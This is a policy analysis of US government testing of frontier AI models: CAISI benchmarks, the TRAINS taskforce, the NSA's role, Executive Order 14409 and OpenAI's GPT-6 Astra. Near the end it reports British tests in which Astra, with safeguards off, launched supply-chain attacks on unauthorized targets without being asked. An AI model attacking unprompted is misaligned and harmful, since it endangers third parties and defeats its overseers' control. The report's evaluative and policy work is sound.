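The gap between two months and eight comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before it saw any results. Two of them, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2, use nonpublic tasks, so a developer can't easily train a model on the answers. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, to make sure it was running the model properly. The scores below, in percent of tasks solved, come from six of the nine benchmarks.

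| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
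| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |

DeepSeek's model does well on science and mathematics questions but falls far behind on the tests in the top three rows, which DeepSeek did not include in its own report.

CAISI combined these scores into a single number using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. CAISI fitted these values to all the results and rescaled them so that each additional 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a typical task, GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of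 success. CAISI measured the lag by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which is about eight months older.

The eight-month figure is less informative for a security official than it sounds. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so hacking makes up only a fifth of the figure, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest.

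CAISI had evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in a similar way five months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5. But the model narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI also measured political bias and found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and about 7 percent when asked in English.

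The most useful published evaluation for judging a threat is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which CAISI and the British institute released together on July 23, 2026. It covers only hacking and measures how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 can get through an attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes used ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent and never gained full control of the target. The leading American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2 percent and gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases.

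The institutes also built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to break into. But an attacker with a free copy of the model can try more than ten times, and the model's safeguards didn't hinder the attacks. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

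Such a report appears after the model is already available to anyone, so it cannot delay the release. It can still help defenders prepare and buyers choose. The published evaluations of V4 Pro and the two Kimi models do not test whether the models help with chemical or biological weapons. The omission may be deliberate, since publishing those results would show attackers which models are most useful to them.

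### The TRAINS taskforce

AISI founded TRAINS on November 20, 2024, four weeks after Biden issued NSM-25. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, officials presented it as a way to put the memorandum's government-wide approach into practice. They named five domains for joint research and testing, and left room for others:

- radiological and nuclear security
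- chemical and biological security
- cybersecurity
- critical infrastructure
- conventional military capabilities

AISI chaired the TRAINS taskforce. The Defense Department's first representatives included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. Homeland Security's included its cyber agency, CISA. The Department of Health's only first representative was the National Institutes of Health, which funds and conducts medical research. Energy had by far the most organizations, because ten of its national laboratories joined. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists them as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River.

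Members are supposed to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they develop new benchmarks and methods, assess national security risks and conduct red-team exercises. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI. Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for safety experts to evaluate models before release and see whether people could use them to do harm, according to PNNL (2024).

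When the taskforce began, Trump had just won the election and was planning to repeal the order behind AISI, so Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the institute's future. TRAINS survived the change of president and grew to include participants from more than ten agencies as of May 2026. NIST didn't name the new ones or explain what it counts as an agency. The first members came from only five departments, but counting the NSA, CISA and each laboratory separately brings the founding total well above ten. It is therefore unclear how much the taskforce has grown.

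Accounts of TRAINS's role in testing also differ. *US to evaluate upcoming models* says that TRAINS itself evaluates the models companies submit. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI is in charge of the evaluations, and that people from other agencies "may participate" and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST's account is more likely to be right because NIST runs CAISI.

Very little is public about what the taskforce has produced. NIST's account of it includes no charter, budget, meeting schedule or results, and no joint risk assessment has appeared under its name. CAISI built some of the private benchmarks in the first DeepSeek evaluation with other federal agencies, so taskforce members may have contributed to them, but NIST doesn't mention TRAINS there. Some secrecy is reasonable in a group that studies how models could help build weapons, but that doesn't explain why the list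 of members should be secret.

The taskforce's official status is also unclear. NIST last updated its account of the taskforce on May 4, 2026, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, the memorandum the taskforce was meant to carry out. No public document has replaced the memorandum as a basis for TRAINS. Agencies can keep meeting without one, but no known rule requires departments to keep sending people.

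### Settling disagreements without command

Suppose CAISI's testers find that a model completes a practice break-in in one of ten attempts, while the NSA's testers find that it succeeds in five of ten. A taskforce of specialists is a good place to explain the difference. One team may have given the model more time or better tools, and both can repeat the test under the same conditions. They can do this without a budget or the power to give orders, as long as they are willing to show each other how they got their results.

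Disagreements are harder to resolve when taskforce members accept the same test result but differ on what to do about it. For hacking, the NSA's director settles the matter outside the taskforce by deciding whether a model is "covered". The chair of TRAINS can argue with him but has no vote. For biological weapons, no public order assigns anyone the equivalent decision. If the National Institutes of Health thought a model harmless and an Energy Department laboratory thought it dangerous, the taskforce could record both opinions but would have no known way to choose between them.

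The events of June 2026 suggest that the taskforce carries little weight in disputes over authority. Some officials thought that Order 14409 gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Two of the agencies given that work, the NSA and CISA, had belonged to TRAINS from the start. Yet press accounts of the dispute describe White House officials telling CAISI to stop publishing and do not mention the taskforce. In October the White House planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials into its own offices, citing coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

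The chair does have some leverage, because developers signed their agreements with the center, and a laboratory that wants to examine an unreleased model has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Agencies also give up little by joining, since nobody on the taskforce can give them orders, which may be why TRAINS outlasted the administration that created it. Giving the chair authority over members would require cabinet secretaries to obey a small office inside NIST, and no president is likely to ask that of them.

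Access gave the center more leverage before June, however. The channel for submitting models under Order 14409 has since made Treasury, the NSA and CISA less dependent on the center. Restoring NSM-25's 30-day rule for sharing test results would probably help the taskforce more than a budget would, because its members can't reconcile results they haven't seen.

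## The NSA and the intelligence agencies

Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) its own way to access unreleased models and lets the agency's director decide which models count as "covered". The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and hacks foreign computer networks. It is part of the Defense Department and is also one of the intelligence agencies overseen by the Director of National Intelligence. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks.

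The NSA also defends networks. Its director is the "National Manager" for national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on. If a model can find unknown software flaws, the agency's hackers would like to use it against foreign networks, and its defenders need to know what a foreign hacker could do with it. The NSA also knows of flaws that the public doesn't, so it can judge a model's discoveries better than most testers.

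Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Officials told the New York Times that the agency was testing the model on the defenses of American military networks and checking how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over Commerce's June restriction, which was aimed at foreigners.

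Rudd has also set up a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A Cyber Command officer leads it, but most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center.

### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, a month before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The center combined the agency's existing AI security work, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*. Nakasone wanted it to use foreign intelligence in developing best practices and evaluation methods. He put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private companies, and said it would help industry understand threats to its intellectual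 property, The Record reports. The center was also meant to oversee the development and integration of AI in national security systems, according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023).

Both purposes are about protecting AI systems from enemies. The NSA still describes the center as a way to defend the "attack surface" that AI opens up, meaning the places where an intruder could get in or interfere. Biden later used NSM-25 to give the center the task of running classified tests of whether a model is itself dangerous.

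Congress put the center into law on December 23, 2024, in the intelligence authorization act attached to that year's defense bill. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* gave the NSA's director 90 days to establish the center and assigned it two functions. The first is to develop guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The second is to promote the secure use of AI by military contractors and the managers of national security systems. The director can add any function he considers appropriate.

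The director can't close the center before December 23, 2027, and he must explain the closure to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months in advance. Commerce's center has no such protection. But the statute protects the NSA's center more than its testing, because the director may add model testing to its functions but doesn't have to. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), a Senate version of the law, included a test bed for researchers, access to proprietary models and coordination with NIST, but the law that passed has none of these.

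The center's early guidance covered fairly ordinary security problems, such as how to deploy an AI system that another organization built and how to protect training data. A year after Congress established the center by statute, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires guidance on a harder problem, defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. The NSA's director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary catch up or sabotage American systems, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it.

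The law sets no deadline for this guidance, and the director may issue it in classified form. A small laboratory whose staff have no security clearances might then be unable to read advice on protecting its model weights.

Companies can also work with the center directly. In NSPM-11, Trump told the NSA, acting through the center, to join Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence in forming partnerships with willing companies by October 3, 2026. The White House text mentions shared threat intelligence, joint security research and help with vetting employees. It singles out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers to copy some of its abilities without stealing the weights.

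It is unclear how far these partnerships have progressed. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that there were many conversations with frontier developers. He didn't name the developers or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government network, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. All three differ from assessing whether the model itself is dangerous.

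### Foreign AI, American laboratories and American models

Intelligence agencies assess foreign AI, protect American laboratories from spies and, in the NSA's case, evaluate American models. Officials often discuss these three jobs as if they were one, but an agency that does one well may be poorly suited to another.

Assessing foreign AI is the most traditional of the three. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, from chips and models to government policies. The director's office, ODNI, coordinates this work, and its National Intelligence Council writes assessments that draw on all the agencies. Commerce's testers can download and measure an open-weight Chinese model, but studying one that a Chinese laboratory keeps secret, or finding out what the Chinese military plans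 to do with it, requires intelligence collection.

The CIA collects such secrets abroad, mainly from human sources. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in June that tracking emerging technologies was his highest priority, "right up there with China", and compared the abilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons". He is reorganizing the agency around cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to the CIA's task because a country can copy a model far more easily than a warhead.

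The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee approved in May, would require the National Intelligence Council to assess the risks at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. The council would also have to assess the risks before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government.

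The Defense Department has other intelligence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign militaries, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. In the Senate bill, they appear mostly as users of AI. The Director of National Intelligence would consult them in a review of how AI supports decisions about lethal targets. The director would also write rules for AI agents on intelligence networks, after considering requirements to log what agents do and reverse unauthorized actions. This is a rare proposal on loss of control of AI, although it covers only agents that use the agencies' own information.

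Protecting American laboratories is counterintelligence work. The FBI investigates spying and trade-secret theft inside the United States, so it would normally handle the case of an employee who copied a model's weights for a foreign government. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the FBI's director, but the public text doesn't assign the bureau any task by name, even in the passage on vetting company employees. The FBI can still investigate a theft, but other agencies have instructions to help laboratories prevent one.

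Under NSM-25, ODNI had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Trump rescinded that instruction with the rest of the memorandum. By then Congress had given the NSA a similar task in the law on security guidance, which gives the work a firmer legal basis than the memorandum did.

The Senate bill would also start a three-year pilot program in which the NSA's center shares intelligence with AI companies about theft, sabotage and misuse. The NSA couldn't exclude a company for its political views, but only companies that serve the Defense Department or an intelligence agency could join. A laboratory without such contracts would get no warnings through the program, even if foreign spies wanted to steal its model weights.

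Evaluating American models is the agencies' newest and most contentious job. Unlike their work against spies and thieves, it involves judging an American company's product, which can affect the company's business. NSPM-11 gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Those methods are for deciding whether the government can rely on a system. Whether a model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands is a separate question, since a reliable model can also be dangerous.

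### The case for intelligence agencies

Spy agencies and Commerce were already at odds in the spring of 2026 over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026). The NSA's best argument for a role in testing is that it knows real attackers. A benchmark can show that a model breaks into a certain kind of router. That result is more urgent if foreign hackers are already trying to break into such routers, which the NSA may know from its own spying. Its staff have the clearances and secure facilities to use this knowledge in a test.

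Money also gives the intelligence agencies an advantage over Commerce's center, which got at most $10 million for 2026. The NSA's budget is classified, but the Senate bill would authorize $568 million for the Director of National Intelligence's management account alone. That account doesn't pay for the NSA's testing, so the comparison shows only how small the center is beside the intelligence agencies.

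Secrecy also has some advantages. Merve Hickok, a critic of Order 14409, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) to the other things the secrecy covers. A column in Semafor's *View* argues that early testing gives the government a head start in both attack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway.

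Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). He is probably right, but the NSA can have those tools without having the final say on which American models are dangerous. The NSA's British counterparts, for example, have said they got access to Mythos through their country's AI Security Institute, Axios reports.

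### Secrecy and domestic limits

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, says a developer can't refuse the label even if it declines to hand over its model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him complaining of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The government has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, noted in a letter that the NSA's director decides when that is. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) linked this power to reports that the White House had told Commerce's center to stop publishing its findings.

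Hickok objects more broadly that Order 14409 doesn't require unclassified reports to Congress or give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, a role in checking the tests. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out how the NSA set its threshold or whether it applies the threshold consistently. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, which seems right because the NSA spies on some of them.

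Semafor's column argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so there is little to keep secret. That doesn't help a developer that gets the label and wants to know why. The congressional intelligence committees can ask for classified results but can't freely discuss them in public, and a company can't respond to findings it hasn't seen.

Testers can still publish scores while keeping their questions secret, as Commerce's center did when it used nonpublic tasks to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Senate bill would open the NSA's work a little by having the agency's center run a subsidized test bed where outside researchers could examine unreleased models with the developers' consent. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published only to protect classified or proprietary information. The bill would direct the NSA to draw on computing resources from Order 14110, even though Trump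 had revoked that order sixteen months earlier.

Americans have also long been wary of spy agencies working at home. Congress barred the CIA from police work and internal security in 1947, and surveillance law limits what the NSA may collect on Americans. Testing a model that a company has handed over voluntarily is not surveillance, but cooperation could spread to users' conversations, which may be on the same company's servers. Hickok notes that Order 14409 doesn't mention privacy or civil liberties, although it could give an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on ordinary people's data.

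Kosiba answers that people will "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. NSPM-11 also forbids unlawful surveillance with AI, and the Senate bill states that its pilot program authorizes no new collection on Americans. These limits are useful, but the agencies would largely be checking their own compliance. The committee also proposed barring the Director of National Intelligence from police and internal security functions. Five months later, Trump put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of domestic AI policy as well.

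### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

The NSA sometimes benefits when security flaws in software go unfixed. If an AI model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, the agency's cybersecurity staff want the maker to fix it, while its hackers may want to use it against a foreign government first. An evaluator that doesn't conduct espionage wouldn't face this choice.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence, military or law enforcement use. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security take part alongside the intelligence agencies, so the NSA can't decide alone. But the NSA provides the secretariat, and the public rarely learns how the officials decided in a particular case.

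This is a reasonable answer to the objection when an agency finds flaws only occasionally. But a frontier model could find them much faster than a committee can discuss them, and every week of delay leaves American users exposed to anyone else whose model finds the same flaw. The Senate bill has a section on reviewing AI security vulnerabilities under the process, which suggests its drafters thought they needed to spell out how the process applies to AI.

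The process also has little to do with the model's own abilities. Suppose the NSA's testers find that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into a foreign telephone network. They could advise the developer to train the model to refuse such work, or keep the finding to themselves and ask for a copy without the safeguards. There is no public evidence that the NSA has held back a warning for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it did, because both the benchmark and the results are classified.

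## Order 14409 and the dispute over who tests models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could break into major operating systems by itself. Section 3 of the order gives security officials a way to examine such models before release, although Commerce's testing center, CAISI, was already doing much the same under its own agreements.

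### From the benchmark to early access

The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, to jointly "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. This probably means a secret set of hacking tasks and a secret way of scoring them. The three agencies must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST).

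They also need a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. NIST isn't on this second list, so Commerce has no assured say in the threshold, though it can comment on how the test works.

Read literally, the sentence lets the NSA's director set the threshold but doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The lobbying firm BGR says in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he makes the final determination. That is probably how it works, since there is little left to decide once the threshold is fixed and the model has a score.

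A developer can then ask officials whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

The 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone else in December. The government's window would open on September 1 at the earliest and close before the October 1 release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week.

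The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders, especially those who run critical infrastructure, find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

Trump gave no instructions for what should happen if the testers find something alarming. Officials can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but it has no duty under the order to act on the warning or to wait.

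The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials can do under that one section. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could restrict two of Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the arrangement voluntary in form but backed by "significant institutional architecture". The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing, overlooking the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier.

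| Task in the order | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defense of national security systems and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems; Defense | July 2 |
| Issue directives for civilian federal systems and widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
| Form the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
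| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides the threshold | August 1 |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |
| Expand federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Prioritize prosecution of AI-enabled hacking and fraud | Attorney General | No date |

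### Treasury's clearinghouse

The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in July in the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The announcement came after the July 2 deadline, but the clearinghouse was already operating by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Treasury runs it with support from Defense and Homeland Security, and open-source software providers take part.

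The staff check flaws, distribute patches and coordinate who scans which programs. Without that coordination, ten companies might all spend money using AI models to find the same flaw in the same program. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* notes that the staff had started taking in flaws "from across industries and sectors" by the time of the announcement.

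Treasury is an odd choice for this, since most of the software involved is unrelated to banking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement at the launch was mainly about protecting financial institutions. He had also pushed within the administration for stricter attention to security, which may explain the choice better than his department's expertise does.

The Congressional Research Service expects the clearinghouse to help infrastructure operators if the information reaches them in time. But it warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. An intruder in Gold Eagle's files might find a list of unpatched flaws.

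### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline", which was the previous Saturday. The official would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

White House staff went through the final version with invited companies the next day. The chipmaker Nvidia sent staff, and companies without an invitation learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

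Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official said of the framework, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast ..."

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people briefed at the August meetings, who told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. If the leak is accurate, officials changed the order's terms by excluding open models, which the order doesn't mention, and by broadening its focus from cyber capabilities to national security risks in general.

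The framework's exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A warning before release is therefore more useful for an open model. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, whose developers have no reason to cooperate. He is right about Chinese models, but the framework also excludes American open models.

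The administration wants more American open models. On the day White House staff told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI. He called it vital for startups that can't otherwise get the most advanced systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials may have feared that a month's wait would put American open models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, which face no wait.

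The administration hasn't published a list of participating companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. It is not known who the trusted partners are or whether any foreign government could be one.

### Mythos and the abandoned draft

Anthropic ran its own trusted-partner scheme before the government had one. In the spring, it gave Mythos Preview to 50 organizations so they could find and patch their own flaws. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House objected when the company wanted to add another 70. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government. Anthropic did not say whether it would contest their authority to limit the preview. Under Order 14409, the government helps choose the partners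 from the start.

The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over military uses of its models when the dispute arose. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss government use of Mythos. Both sides called the meeting productive. People familiar with it told Axios that the next steps would concern departments other than the Pentagon.

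Cairncross's office met technology companies and their trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By late May the White House had moved to the broader idea of early access to models meant for anyone, not just governments.

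Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on May 21, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend, according to Ben Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed twelve days later allowed 30.

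He also added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. The two texts were otherwise nearly the same. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but not stopped it. BGR considers the voluntary framework a workable start.

### The fight over CAISI

Little is publicly known about the dispute between Commerce and the security offices. CAISI announced three new testing agreements on May 5. Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal* reports that the announcement had disappeared from Commerce's website by the following Monday, and that neither Commerce nor the White House answered Reuters' questions about it. Three weeks later, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the leading role in a new testing process. These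 events show that Commerce lost ground, but not who wanted that or why.

In a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished the order. In June, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over testing.

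White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that "the entire administration is working closely together" and praised Cairncross's work. In the quoted statement, she did not deny either instruction.

According to the same people, Cairncross and Bessent wanted security to count for more in judging models, and the order was a victory for both. Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the industry down, so moving the work to a different one wouldn't have satisfied him. OpenAI publicly sided with CAISI. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. That is a fair point, though OpenAI also has an interest in dealing with testers it already knows.

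Commerce's position is the least clear. Secretary Howard Lutnick had reshaped the center himself, and its agreements with developers were its main claim to testing models. But it lacked stable leadership. In April the White House forced out the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

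In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI keep its role and publish where possible. He called the NSA's expertise "critical" and asked that CAISI and the NSA work together. He argued that CAISI's published tests help outside researchers and warn American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. According to the Associated Press, more members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped.

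The official reason for the halt, according to unnamed sources, was temporary. Agencies were supposed to have the benchmark and framework ready by August 1, and the White House said the framework was ready by then. But the center was still not publishing in November, and the only known exception to the halt was its July assessment of Kimi K3. Pausing because of the order is a plausible explanation for the halt in June, but a much weaker one for its continuing into November.

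### GPT-6 Astra in the procedure

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was nominally the first major test of the framework. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, had gone on sale only after the administration delayed and then approved it, according to Transformer, although no statute or order required its approval.

On August 7, three days after the White House meeting on the framework, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. It confirmed that rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). A closed model that its own developer considers a critical cyber risk appears to fit the leaked definition exactly, although OpenAI's scale is not the NSA's. Nothing public indicates whether the NSA's director designated Astra.

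OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, exactly 30 days after the White House meeting, which would have allowed enough time for a full review. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI could have given the government access earlier under its older agreement with CAISI.

It is also unclear who the trusted partners were. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT customers access "over the coming days". If the first organizations to get access were the trusted partners, they had very little time to patch anything before the wider release. But the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, who more closely resemble the order's trusted partners. It is not publicly known whether officials helped choose these testers.

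Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported results from testing an early version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against unauthorized targets without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

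This result points to a weakness in the order even within its chosen subject. Trump asked for a benchmark of cyber capabilities, which measures whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. The British test also measured whether a model would attack without being told. Scoring above or below the NSA's threshold doesn't establish whether a model would do that. The NSA may test for unprompted attacks as well, but the order doesn't require it to.

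### Objections and replies

Critics of the order's narrow scope point out that it would not cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The AI Now Institute thinks the framework, as leaked, ignores many core AI safety concerns. Defenders can reply that Mythos made hacking the urgent problem and that CAISI still tests for biological and other risks. That reply was stronger before the White House weakened CAISI. It would be stronger again if "national security risks" in the leaked definition turned out to include biology, but the government would then have to decide who tests for biological risks, since none of the three agencies in charge specializes in biology.

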